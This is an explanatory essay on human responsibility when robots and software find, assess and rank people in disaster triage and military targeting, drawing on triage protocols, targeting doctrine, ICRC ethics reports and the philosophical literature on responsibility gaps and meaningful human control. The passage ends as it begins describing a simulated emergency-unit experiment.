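# Human responsibility when machines find and assess people in triage and targeting

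## How machines find and assess people, and who decides

Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care when there are too few responders for all of them. Targeting is the military process of finding, identifying, selecting and attacking a person or object, and then assessing the result. Medics and soldiers have long done this work with their own eyes, a radio and a map. Drones, ground robots and software now do some of it. They search an area, pick out people, estimate who is badly hurt or who belongs to an enemy force, and rank them.

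A machine has an auxiliary role when it searches, measures, ranks or recommends and a person decides what happens next. It has a deciding role when its output takes effect without a person separately judging the case. Whether an officially auxiliary system stays auxiliary in use depends largely on what the person deciding can see, which depends on everything the machine did earlier.

### One casualty and one suspected combatant

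Machines can apply the same five steps to a woman injured in an explosion at a chemical plant and to a man whom an army suspects of fighting for its enemy. The steps are search, detection, assessment, ranking, and finally a decision with the action that follows from it.

The search for the woman begins with a drone over the plant. Hughes, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models*, describe the team of air and ground robots they built for a triage competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their drone carries a colour camera for daylight and a heat-sensing camera for the night, and the operators watch the robots' positions on a map. The search for the man may go through data rather than over an area of ground. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support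 Systems in Military Targeting*, describe software that can flag someone because his daily movements correlate with those of people already under suspicion. An analyst sees the names the software flags, but usually sees nothing about the people it passed over.

In triage, the drone's software detects casualties by drawing a box around each human shape, converting it to a map position and assigning the casualty a number. It treats any new sighting within two metres of a known casualty as the same person. This prevents it from counting one person several times, but could also merge two people lying side by side. In targeting, a person may appear on screen as a marker based on several kinds of evidence. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which software combines intercepted calls, satellite images of hidden vehicles and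 civilians' social media posts about unusual military movement.

The assessment step covers the woman's physical condition and whether the man belongs to an armed group. Sensors can measure part of the woman's condition. A ground robot drives up to her, estimates her heart rate from tiny colour changes in her skin as blood flows, detects her breathing by radar, and plays instructions through a loudspeaker to check whether she responds. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) combines drone video with chest-worn sensors and sorts soldiers into low, mild and severe injury. No sensor measures membership of an armed group, so software infers the man's status from what he does, where he goes and whom he calls, and shows the analyst a confidence level. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what may be attacked, makes that status decisive.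 It also protects a fighter whose wounds have put him out of action, so the man's physical condition matters as well.

Ranking puts people in order. In the system of Hughes and colleagues, a responder carries an Android device that shows a summary panel and an icon for each casualty, coloured by severity. Each icon opens a full report and a photograph. The analyst in the targeting example receives a ranked list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate, meaning the expected harm to nearby civilians and civilian property.

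A person then decides what to do. A medic walks to the woman, or an ambulance leaves with another patient. For the man, the analyst picks an entry and asks the software for ways to attack that target. In the memo's scenario, the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead, and the software warns that the available munition has a larger blast radius. A commander and a military lawyer then consider real alternatives, all drawn up by software, and weigh the risk that the target escapes against the risk to bystanders.

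### Triage categories

Ordinary emergency care aims at the best outcome for each patient. In a mass casualty incident, the aim becomes the best outcome for the greatest number, according to *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008), which proposed a national guideline for the United States. In its scheme, SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport), a responder first tells everyone who can walk to go to a certain place, then asks the rest to wave. Responders then assess people individually, starting with those who lie still or are plainly bleeding to death, followed by those who waved and then those who walked.

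The responder then gives quick treatment where it can save a life, such as stopping major bleeding or opening an airway. Next, the responder checks whether the casualty obeys commands or moves with purpose, has a pulse in the limbs, is breathing without distress, and has any major bleeding under control. The flowchart in *SALT Triage*, a handout from the University of Rochester Medical Center, leads from these checks to five categories.

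| Colour | Category | How a casualty gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Minimal | Breathes, passes all four checks, has only minor injuries |
| Yellow | Delayed | Breathes, passes all four checks, has more than minor injuries |
| Red | Immediate | Breathes, fails a check, is likely to survive given current resources |
| Grey | Expectant | Breathes, fails a check, is unlikely to survive given current resources |
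| Black | Dead | Does not breathe |

Whether a patient is red or grey depends on the available resources as well as the patient's condition. The woman at the plant may be red with sixteen ambulances on the scene and grey with four, even if her condition is the same, so no sensor pointed at her could determine her category. The committee therefore wanted responders to reassess grey patients repeatedly as help arrives. Some older schemes had no grey category. A paramedic quoted in Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised* (2021) explains that if one responder tags a dying patient black, the next may see the patient breathing and not know how to interpret the tag.

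Some triage rules are simple enough for a machine to apply. START (simple triage and rapid treatment), which SALT was meant to improve on, relies almost entirely on measurements. In the version that *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity Scale* applied to earthquake victims, anyone who can walk is classed as minor and anyone who cannot breathe unaided is classed as deceased. A patient who cannot walk is classed as delayed if she takes fewer than 30 breaths a minute, has a systolic blood pressure above 80 and follows commands. Everyone else is classed as immediate. Because the rules are so simple, a man with a bullet in his chest who can still walk across a car park is classed as minor (green), as the Mayo Clinic paramedic points out.

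A category also depends on the rule that produced it. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage in an Adult Trauma Population* used a third method, Sort, as its reference standard. SALT identified 94.9% of the patients classified as immediate under Sort, but only 1.3% of those classified as delayed. META, another disaster triage system, identified 91.5% and 28.9%. The 2008 committee had already conceded that no accepted measure of a correct triage decision existed. The reported accuracy of a triage robot therefore depends on whose categories are treated as correct.

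### The targeting cycle

Under NATO's definition, a target can be a place, a building or a thing, but also one person or several, as long as forces can act on it by lethal or other means to bring about some effect. The United States has entered a reservation because its own definition is narrower. Planners distinguish deliberate targeting from dynamic targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes deliberate targeting as planning mostly 72 to 96 hours ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets identified too late to include in the plan.

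Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial military reference, gives the sequence's common nickname, the kill chain. Finding means detecting something that might be a target, fixing means confirming what it is and exactly where, and tracking means keeping it in view. In the "target" step, staff check the candidate against the law, the rules of engagement and the lists of protected sites, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Engaging is the attack, and assessing is the first look at its effects. Search and detection in the five-step chain correspond to finding, most of that chain's assessment happens during fixing and tracking, and its ranking and decision both fall within the "target" step. If the aircraft that detects the man also carries a weapon, several of these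 steps can run together and the approval gets much shorter.

No single person did all of this even before AI. The Air Force doctrine quotes the general who led the Air Force's part in the 2011 Libya operation as saying that a targeting centre developed about 75% of the targets and produced roughly three-quarters of the collateral damage estimates. A pilot or commander at the end of such a chain was already relying on other people's judgments, and software adds more judgments, made by people who are harder to contact.

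### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses data to inform or recommend a human decision. It may describe a situation, forecast what will happen or propose a course of action. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It compares sensor data with a target profile that people set in advance. It need not contain AI, and some definitions cover landmines. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the main difference between the two systems is how each leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter attacks him unless something intervenes, while the same error in a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

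A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The same equipment can allow both. The American Patriot air defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. Who decides depends on the setting and the crew's orders, so a product's label is poor evidence of it.

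### When a ranking settles the decision

The 2008 triage committee remarked that 30 victims with 4 ambulances is a different problem from 30 victims with 16. Suppose that software has assessed 30 casualties at the chemical plant, marked ten of them red and listed those ten in order. Each of the four ambulances takes one patient. The officer in charge has a minute to decide, looks at the list and sends the first four patients but not the woman, who is fifth.

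The officer formally made the decision, but SALT does not distinguish among red patients, so he had no reason under his protocol to depart from the list. He also had no time to form a reason of his own. If the software had swapped the fourth and fifth names, he would have approved that list just as readily and sent the last ambulance for the woman. The ranking alone therefore determined who travelled. But if the officer can open the reports or ask a medic beside the woman, his approval can change the outcome, and the machine's role is then auxiliary in practice as well as in name.

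Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. The display can make this worse. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes remote triage that shows a category and one confidence score for each casualty, so that the operator sees "a decision to approve, not the uncertainty behind it". Someone under rubble whom no sensor picked up is not on the list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that target lists also shape the decision before any human is involved.

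Meaningful human control means that outcomes follow human reasons and can be traced to people who understood the system, which requires more than a signature. Longo takes two conditions for it from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people in charge, including when those reasons change. Tracing requires that at least one responsible person or institution understands what the system can do and what its effects may be. An officer with a minute to review a list probably meets neither condition, though someone who tested the ranking and set its limits beforehand might.

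### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the woman dies, and an inquiry finds that the robot misread her breathing. People will ask who was responsible, and "responsible" can mean at least five things.

The misreading helped cause her death, along with the explosion and the shortage of ambulances, and a machine can be a cause just as a person can. A duty applies before anything goes wrong. The officer was supposed to check the list, and the manufacturer was supposed to test the sensor on people covered in dust. Someone who fails in a duty is not always blameworthy, since it is unfair to blame an officer for missing an error he had no means of noticing. Legal liability follows its own rules, and a court may order an organisation to pay compensation even if no individual did anything blameworthy. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, here perhaps the woman's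 family or a public inquiry, and to bear the consequences.

In targeting too, a commander can owe an explanation for the death of a man who turned out to be a delivery driver, even if every check was reasonable. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behaviour came between human choice and result. Longo, again following Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, distinguishes four kinds: nobody deserves blame, nobody involved can explain the decision to those affected, public bodies give citizens no account, or nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Closing one gap can leave the others open. For example, a complete log may let an agency explain the woman's death without showing that anyone was in a position to prevent it.

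### What the two fields share, and where they part

In both triage and targeting, machines must assess people quickly, with little data, and through sensors alone. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes field tests in which robots had to assess 20 simulated casualties without touching them. The robots worked through fog, dust and noise, some casualties were hidden under debris or inside vehicles, and faster assessments earned extra points. Real examples to learn from are scarce, so Ahmad and colleagues filmed healthy cadets acting out injuries. They then adjusted some of the cadets' vital signs with a model trained on records of intensive care patients, so that a cadet acting out an arm injury had readings like those of patients who were bleeding. An army has a similar difficulty because it may never confirm whether the people it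 suspected were fighters.

Triage and targeting have opposite aims, so their errors have different consequences. Marking a lightly injured man red sends help to someone who could have waited, while marking a civilian as a fighter may kill him. Overtriage, the practice of rating people as more urgent than they are, also does harm. The 2008 committee cites a review that found outcomes got worse almost in proportion to it. Consent differs too, because a conscious casualty can ask for help or refuse it, and medics presume that an unconscious one would want it, whereas nobody agrees to be a target. Strikes are also irreversible, whereas a responder can correct a wrong triage colour while the patient is alive.

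The last difference is that casualties generally want rescuers to find them, while combatants hide. A combatant's side may also feed false sensor data to the software looking for him, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways list among the ways such systems fail. Battlefield triage falls somewhere between, since the wounded want help but an enemy may be shooting at the helicopters that bring it. The technology also moves between the fields, and Longo warns that software built to identify vulnerable people could later be used to pick out weak targets.

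## Arguments for and against leaving the decision to a person

Suppose the machine decides in both cases. At the chemical plant, software sends out the ambulances by its own ranking, and the injured woman gets none because the robot misread her breathing. In the war, an autonomous weapon kills the man, a delivery driver who matched its target profile. A tired medic or a frightened soldier could have made the same mistakes. Anyone who wants a person to decide must therefore show that machines would make more of these mistakes, or that a machine's mistake is worse than a person's in some other way. Philosophers have mostly argued the latter.

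### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reconstruct his argument in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if he could foresee and control what caused it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control what a learning machine will do.
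3. So it is not fair to blame anybody for the harm that such a machine does.

Matthias thought that societies must either do without learning machines or accept harms for which nobody is to blame. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied this worry to autonomous weapons by considering who could be blamed for what they do. As Nyholm summarises the argument in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), the programmers cannot fully predict what the weapon will do, the commanding officer's orders do not fully determine it, and blaming the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer from punishment. Sparrow held that a war is fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he opposed such weapons altogether.

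In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a US Army Research Laboratory note, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) disagree with some philosophers who think that a robot could be a moral agent to a limited extent. They imagine a man called John who knows right from wrong but cannot care about anything. Punishment might change his behaviour, but it would not hold him to account in the ordinary sense, because he is indifferent to it. Robots have the further problem that engineers copy them and replace their software. By the time of an inquiry, the robot that misread the woman's breathing may be running a different program.

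If the machine cannot be responsible, the argument depends on what a person must foresee to be responsible. The officer who activates the weapon cannot foresee that it will kill this driver on this road, but he may know that it sometimes mistakes civilians for fighters. Nyholm gives the example of dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Someone who uses it knowing that nobody can predict what it will do is responsible for the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise hold that a properly trained commander can be culpable for civilian deaths if he knowingly sends out an unpredictable system. Matthias's conclusion then follows only where nobody knew or should have known of the risk.

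Such cases do exist. St Amant and colleagues describe a supply convoy with some driverless trucks, passing through a town where insurgents stage accidents to stop convoys and ambush them. A young man steps into the road and a driverless truck hits him. If a sudden dust storm blinded the sensors, nobody is accountable for the failure to detect him. If conditions were as expected, the people who set up the operation are accountable, and so are the designers if they did not tell the commander about the sensors' limits. A person is accountable if they could plausibly have predicted the moral implications of the robot's behaviour and had an alternative. By that test, an agency that sent a robot into dust it knew the sensors could not handle is to blame for the woman's death. A fault that no reasonable trial would have revealed is bad luck, as it would be if a medic's equipment failed in the same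 way.

It is harder to assign blame for a harm when many people each made a small, excusable contribution to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced such harms long before machine learning. AI adds more people to the chain and some components that none of them can fully explain. Longo describes how responsibility then passes from one group to the next: the designers built only an early version, the testers confirmed it met the requirements, the managers relied on experts, and the operators say the system acted by itself.

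Nyholm's main objection to Sparrow is that a military robot does not act alone. Officers set its goals, engineers change its software, and both can withdraw it. He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because he or she started the robbery and supervises it. In Nyholm's view, there would be a real gap in responsibility if a robot appeared on the battlefield from nowhere, or if people completely lost control of one.

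The comparison is imperfect because the adult wanted the robbery, while the commander did not want the driver dead. A closer comparison is a child who shoots a bystander against the adult's instructions. The adult still seems responsible, because giving a child a gun is reckless, but a commander with good evidence that his weapon was safe was not reckless. Nyholm also counts officers as supervising a robot if they will stop using it when its results displease them. That may protect other drivers in future, but it gave nobody control over the attack that killed the driver.

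Nyholm offers questions for judging which of the people involved is most responsible, but does not settle the answer. The questions include who could stop the machine, who was best placed to watch it, who understood roughly how it worked, and whose preferences it followed. At the plant, the answers might be the officer, the drone operator, the manufacturer and the agency.

### The four gaps in a missed rescue and a mistaken attack

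Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this problem the culpability gap and add three other gaps, which can arise even when a machine does not learn.

| Gap | The woman whom the robot missed | The driver whom the weapon killed |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | No reasonable test would have revealed the sensor fault, so everyone has a fair excuse | The officer relied on sound test results that did not cover a case like this |
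| Moral accountability | The officer cannot tell her family why the software ranked her low | The commander can say that the man matched the profile, but cannot explain why |
| Public accountability | The contractor keeps its ranking method secret, so the agency cannot explain it to an inquiry | The data came from several organisations, and the army cannot tell parliament which of them made the error |
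| Active responsibility | The engineers worked on speed, and nobody thought it was his job to test the robot in dust | The crew knew the law but lacked the training, or the confidence, to resist pressure to use the weapon |

The gaps do harm in different ways. If people can regularly escape blame, they have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. Moral accountability can suffer even when nothing goes wrong. A doctor who cannot say why a program reached a correct diagnosis is less able to answer her patient. Public accountability weakens when discretion moves from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts who do not. Active responsibility applies before the harm, so it is the only kind that could have saved the woman or the driver.

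These harms may not amount to a distinct problem. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs takes a more optimistic view and challenges those who worry about gaps to say when they arise and why they would be bad. Each of the harms above can be remedied without finding anyone to blame. A public fund can pay the woman's family, a regulator can withdraw an unsafe robot, and a contract can oblige the manufacturer to disclose its method. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and replaces it with two narrower ones, one about missing knowledge and one about misaligned control.

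Santoni de Sio and Mecacci partly answer these doubts by dividing the responsibility gap into four, but they deny that one remedy is enough. A compensation scheme settles legal liability by deciding who pays, but it may draw attention away from preventing further deaths, and a rich company can simply afford the payments. Explainable software also has limits, since a system may be understandable only to a few experts, and only long after the event.

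Funds and regulators do not satisfy the desire to see somebody punished. John Danaher calls the result a retribution gap, in which the driver's family want to punish someone but nobody is a fair target. Königs could reply that this desire is no reason to ban a machine. The desire is still dangerous in practice, because an institution under pressure may blame whichever operator was closest to the event.

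### Harm for which nobody is to blame

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some of the deaths autonomous weapons cause, and argue that this can be permissible. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution, and people accept this risk in order to have bridges. In their view, society has a duty to reduce the total risk from a technology and a duty to minimise the risk to each person. If society meets both duties when it uses a robot, and the robot fails as rarely as technology allows, nobody has a moral complaint when it does fail. Where engineers cannot meet a strict standard, they hold that doing the best possible is enough.

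Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but think this reply comes close to assuming what it should prove. Building standards define reasonable care for a bridge in a way everyone can know, but the dispute is about whether anybody can set such a standard for a system that manufacturers, programmers and users all influence. They also object that "as low as technologically feasible" sounds like a matter for engineers alone. Courts used to rely on doctors to define negligent medicine, but became less willing to because a profession's opinion may reflect its own interests.

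The bridge comparison suits triage better than targeting because the people a triage robot puts at risk also stand to benefit from it. People who live near a chemical plant do not know beforehand whether the robot would find them or miss them, so each has a reason to want it if it would find more people than the available responders would. With a weapon, the attacking army benefits while the delivery driver only runs the risk, unless soldiers would have been more likely to kill him. The duty to minimise the risk to each person therefore allows a weapon only if it is safer for people like him than soldiers would be, and a fall in total deaths would not establish that.

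Danaher has also argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. When two red patients need the last ambulance, for instance, one must go without. A person who makes that choice may carry guilt and blame that he does not deserve, and no one has to carry them if a machine makes it instead.

This is a real benefit, but a written protocol or a lottery also relieves the officer, and is easier to explain to the family afterwards. The relief is also uncertain. Longo cites research on remote drone operators which found that distance does not reliably protect them, and some feel remorse even where nobody assigned them any responsibility. In targeting, a commander who weighs a military gain against the expected deaths of bystanders faces a tragic choice, whereas the killing of the driver was a mistake. But the commander's reluctance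 to cause those deaths also helps protect the bystanders, so relieving him of it may do more harm than good.

### Tracking and tracing

A theory of control should include the conditions that would prevent the gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base theirs on the debate about free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own, meaning he accepts that others may hold him accountable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these requirements into two conditions, tracking and tracing, that apply to a whole system of people, machines and organisations.

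*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends on whether a machine's behaviour varies with a person's reasons. An engineer would instead say that a person controls a machine if his actions reliably cause what it does. Suppose that the officer at the plant has this causal control because he must press a button before each ambulance leaves. Twelve more ambulances arrive, but the software keeps ranking casualties as if there were only four, so a man it marked grey an hour ago, who could now be saved, stays at the bottom. If neither the officer nor the software responds to the new ambulances, tracking fails. It also fails if a weapon cannot register surrender, which is a reason to hold fire, and nobody can stop the weapon.

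Tracing requires the same person to understand the system, to understand that others may rightly hold him to account for it, and to be able to fulfil that role. The condition is not met if, for example, an engineer knows the weapon's error rate but has no say over its use, and the commander with full authority has never heard of the error rate.

Neither of the two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow that a self-driving car in its own lane, with signs it can read, may be under meaningful human control without supervision. They doubt that this is true of machines on present-day battlefields, where the morally relevant facts are too hard for a machine to interpret. The conditions count against an unsupervised machine wherever its sensors cannot detect the morally relevant facts, but they count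 equally against a human supervisor who cannot detect them either, so they are not an argument for human decisions as such.

The theory also needs an account of whose reasons count. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians, notes that tracking requires deciding which norms and values the system should follow, and whose. A medic, a rescue agency and a casualty's relatives may disagree about whether a child should go before an adult. A weapon could respond perfectly to its commander's wish to win and still kill the driver too readily.

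Longo objects that theories of control are too demanding, since they assume people can always intervene knowingly and with a full view of the situation. Following the philosopher Maureen Sie, he suggests a lower standard, under which people are responsible if they can generally recognise the reasons that matter in their role, respond to them, and learn over time from praise, blame and review. This is realistic for a dispatcher handling hundreds of alerts, but less satisfactory for an attack on one man, because what the crew learns afterwards does not help him.

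### Dignity and reasons

The arguments so far concern what happens after a machine makes a mistake. The argument from dignity applies even when it makes none. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate to uphold international humanitarian law, set it out after a meeting with experts in the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). In outline:

1. To respect a person's dignity, whoever kills him must have deliberated about whether to use force against him.
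2. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its profile, and no person deliberates about the individual it finds.
3. So killing a person with such a weapon violates his dignity, even if he is a lawful target.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

Soldiers have killed without deliberating about individuals for as long as they have had artillery. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it. If killing requires deliberation about the person killed, much of ordinary warfare is ruled out. The ICRC partly answers this objection by distinguishing how specifically the user chooses what to attack. The user of an ordinary weapon chooses a particular target or group of targets, at a certain place and time. The user of an autonomous weapon specifies a type of target, an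 area and a period of minutes or hours, and does not know exactly what the weapon will attack. On this view, the gunner still intends a particular attack, while the autonomous weapon's user only sets the conditions for one. The difference is a matter of degree, so using an autonomous weapon with a narrow target profile, a small area and a ten-minute limit is not far from what the gunner does. Landmines are at the other extreme, and the ICRC treats them as a primitive case of handing the decision to a machine.

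It is also unclear how much dignity should weigh against lives. A civilian shot by a furious soldier has not been shown more respect than one whom a machine correctly spares. The ICRC replies that the promise of fewer civilian deaths depends on context and lacks evidence, whereas the concern about dignity applies everywhere. But an objection that applies everywhere may not be decisive. If good evidence showed that a weapon halved civilian deaths, those who object on grounds of dignity would have to explain why the process of killing mattered more than the people the weapon spared. The ICRC itself says only that its ethical concerns together could perhaps rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and could limit those that target objects.

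A related argument is that a person can give reasons for an attack. One can ask a human attacker why he killed this man in these circumstances, and he can try to justify it. When an autonomous weapon attacks a man, the cause is that he matched the target profile, but there may be no justification for attacking him there and then. The ICRC thinks that giving reasons is part of what makes people morally responsible and makes others feel justly treated.

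The people who wrote the target profile can supply a reason for an attack, for example that anyone firing a mortar at a town may be attacked. This is a good reason for a general rule, but it leaves out the choice not to apply the rule. A soldier who sees that a lawful target is a terrified conscript may hold his fire, and the ICRC, citing the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, emphasizes this freedom. The same freedom allows another soldier to kill out of revenge, so its value depends on how people use it.

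Triage protocols already reduce people to a few readings, and nobody thinks a paramedic insults a casualty by counting her breaths. The counting serves her, and she would presumably agree to it. Dignity becomes a serious concern when the output is grey or black. Her family might accept that no ambulance could be spared for her, yet object strongly if software assigned that category without anyone looking at her. Longo describes the Aerial Remote Triage System, a protocol for assessing casualties by drone, which has a separate violet category because its designers thought it unethical to declare a person dead from a distance.

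### Judgment of context

A simpler form of the argument from context is that a lawful and decent decision depends on facts that nobody can list in advance. A machine can respond only to what its designers or its training prepared it for, so it will sometimes miss a decisive fact that a person might have noticed.

The ICRC gives the example of programming a weapon to identify enemy combatants. The weapon would have to count regular soldiers, members of armed groups and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, but exclude any of them who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A person can move between these categories in a moment. In 2018 the ICRC found it "highly doubtful" that anyone could program a weapon to do this. Unlike the objection from dignity, this objection depends on the technology. Software now interprets images and language far better than it did in 2018, so the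 ICRC's doubt needs testing against current systems. However, better recognition does not help with facts that are not in the sensor data, such as why a man visits a certain house every evening.

The argument depends on circumstances, so it allows machines to decide in some cases. According to the ICRC, the predictability of an attack depends on the task, the type of target, the surroundings, the length of time and the size of the area. Most of these factors make defence against incoming missiles more predictable, since the targets are objects and their flight is distinctive. A human operator may also be too slow to respond. When an autonomous weapon searches a town for fighters for several hours, all five factors make the attack less predictable.

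Context matters in triage as well, though much of it concerns available resources. The officer may know that a helicopter is ten minutes away, that one hospital has just closed, or that the building above a casualty is about to fall. A programmer can add the number of ambulances to the software, but will find it harder to anticipate everything that might affect whether to send a crew under an unstable roof.

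### The case for machine decisions

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has been the strongest advocate of machine decisions in war. He points out that human soldiers have killed civilians and prisoners out of fear, anger, exhaustion or revenge. A robot has none of these motives and need not shoot first to save itself. It could also combine information from more sensors than a soldier can. If engineers can build a robot that follows the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, Arkin argues, armies should use it to spare civilians. The United States made a similar argument about legal compliance at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in 2017.

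This is a serious moral argument, and someone can find it appealing and still care about responsibility. Arkin wrote in 2007 that the robot is "off the hook regarding responsibility", and his design included a "responsibility advisor", a component meant to assign that responsibility to people. He therefore agrees with St Amant and colleagues that people must answer for what the robot does, and with Nyholm that it is possible for them to do so.

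The ICRC replies that precision depends on more than the weapon itself. A drone with an accurate missile will still kill the wrong man if the intelligence about him was false, and advocates of armed drones had earlier made the same promise of precision. The ICRC gives less weight to the argument that autonomous weapons keep an army's own soldiers out of danger, because remote-controlled weapons do that too, except when an attack comes too fast for anyone to respond.

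Arkin's conclusion also goes further than his reasons support. Fear and revenge lead soldiers to fire when they should not. A machine that warned the soldier, or blocked an attack on a protected site, would prevent some of the resulting deaths without starting any attacks. Anyone defending a machine that attacks on its own must show that it does better than a soldier with such a safeguard, not just better than a soldier without one. It might do better where a person would be too slow, or where a supervisor keeps overriding the machine when it correctly blocks an attack.

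A weapon that reduces total deaths may still be unfair to some people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the simple argument from fewer deaths for ignoring individual rights and the distribution of risk. A delivery driver moves between many addresses, as a courier for an armed group does. If the weapon spares most civilians but repeatedly mistakes drivers for couriers, it puts drivers at greater risk while making other civilians safer. An army that knew of this pattern and kept the targeting profile unchanged could no longer call the drivers' deaths unforeseeable.

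### When the alternative is no help

Arkin compares a machine with a soldier, but in triage the realistic alternative to a machine is sometimes sending nobody. If a robot enters an area too toxic for medics and finds three of the five people there, the two it misses are no worse off than they would have been without it. It would be unreasonable to keep the robot out because nobody could be blamed for missing them.

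This comparison holds only if the robot's error changes nothing else. If the software marks the area as searched, rescuers who would have come an hour later may go elsewhere, leaving the missed casualties worse off because of the robot. Wrongly marking a casualty grey or black can do the same harm. An agency can therefore defend machine decisions that add help much more easily than decisions that cancel it. The defence also stops applying once people are free to decide. Letting software send the first four ambulances may be right when nobody is free to choose, but it may be wrong to let it keep choosing after twenty medics have arrived.

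Nyholm, Lang and a colleague accept that medical software whose workings nobody can inspect creates responsibility gaps, and that these are morally serious if nobody deals with them. They argue that hospitals may use the software if the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility, even for things for which they are not strictly to blame. A rescue agency could similarly promise in advance to investigate every missed casualty and explain the result to the family. This would deal with much of the accountability problem, although an agency that volunteers for responsibility can also define it narrowly. The promise would do nothing for active responsibility unless the investigations led to changes in the robot.

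In triage, the argument from context and the demand for a public explanation hold up best. In Longo's practical version, a drone swarm may search, map and detect hazards by itself, while people keep the authority to judge rescue priorities, the risks to responders, and exceptional cases. He also warns that visibility to the system may gradually become the test of eligibility for rescue, which would exclude people whose needs are hard to measure.

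An army can usually decide not to attack, whereas rescuers have no comparable option. Holding back may mean losing an opportunity or endangering its own troops, but the potential target stays alive while someone checks. The arguments from dignity and from reasons are therefore stronger in targeting than in triage. They are weakest for missile defence, where waiting means that the missile lands.

### Machines that only recommend

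The ICRC warned in 2018 that machines raise ethical questions even when they only advise people, especially if nobody checks their output against other sources before an attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* reports that critics find the common military rule of having an operator in the kill chain too loose, because the operator may have too little time and knowledge. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a supervisor may be ineffective when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human ability.

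Because an analyst approved the attack on the driver, there is somebody to ask about it. But if he had no means of noticing the error, he has the same fair excuse as the officer who activated the autonomous weapon, and the culpability gap remains. People may blame him anyway. The ICRC also describes a "moral buffer", in which the operator treats the machine as a legitimate authority and shifts the responsibility to it. The operator and the institution may then each believe that the other, or the software, made the decision.

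The argument from reasons applies almost fully. If the analyst can say only that the driver was at the top of the list, he has repeated a cause without giving a justification. The argument from dignity also applies, because it requires deliberation about the individual and a person can click without deliberating. A good advisory arrangement can answer only the argument from context. For example, a medic beside the woman can see that she is breathing and overrule the ranking.

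Longo reports that effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. An analyst with ten seconds to review each name may have excellent intentions but lack the knowledge. A dispatcher may see that the ranking is wrong but have no authority to override it. In both cases the machine decides in practice, so any objections to letting a machine decide still apply.

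## Triage experiments: what changes when the machine advises, shares or decides

Researchers can use a simulator to test how much control a person keeps when software gives advice, takes over part of the work or does all of it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, TNO, a Dutch research organisation, built a simulated emergency unit for such tests. Dutch hospitals feared they would reach "code black", when they could no longer give every new patient normal care. The government had introduced a protocol for choosing between patients on non-medical grounds, and the public was arguing about it.

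### One emergency unit, four ways to divide the work

A participant plays the physician on duty. Sixteen patients arrive in quick succession, and the participant sends each to intensive care, a hospital ward or home. Intensive care has three beds and the ward has six. A card for each patient shows how severe the symptoms are, how fit the patient is, and social facts such as age, family and profession. Patients get worse while they wait and may die before the participant reaches them.

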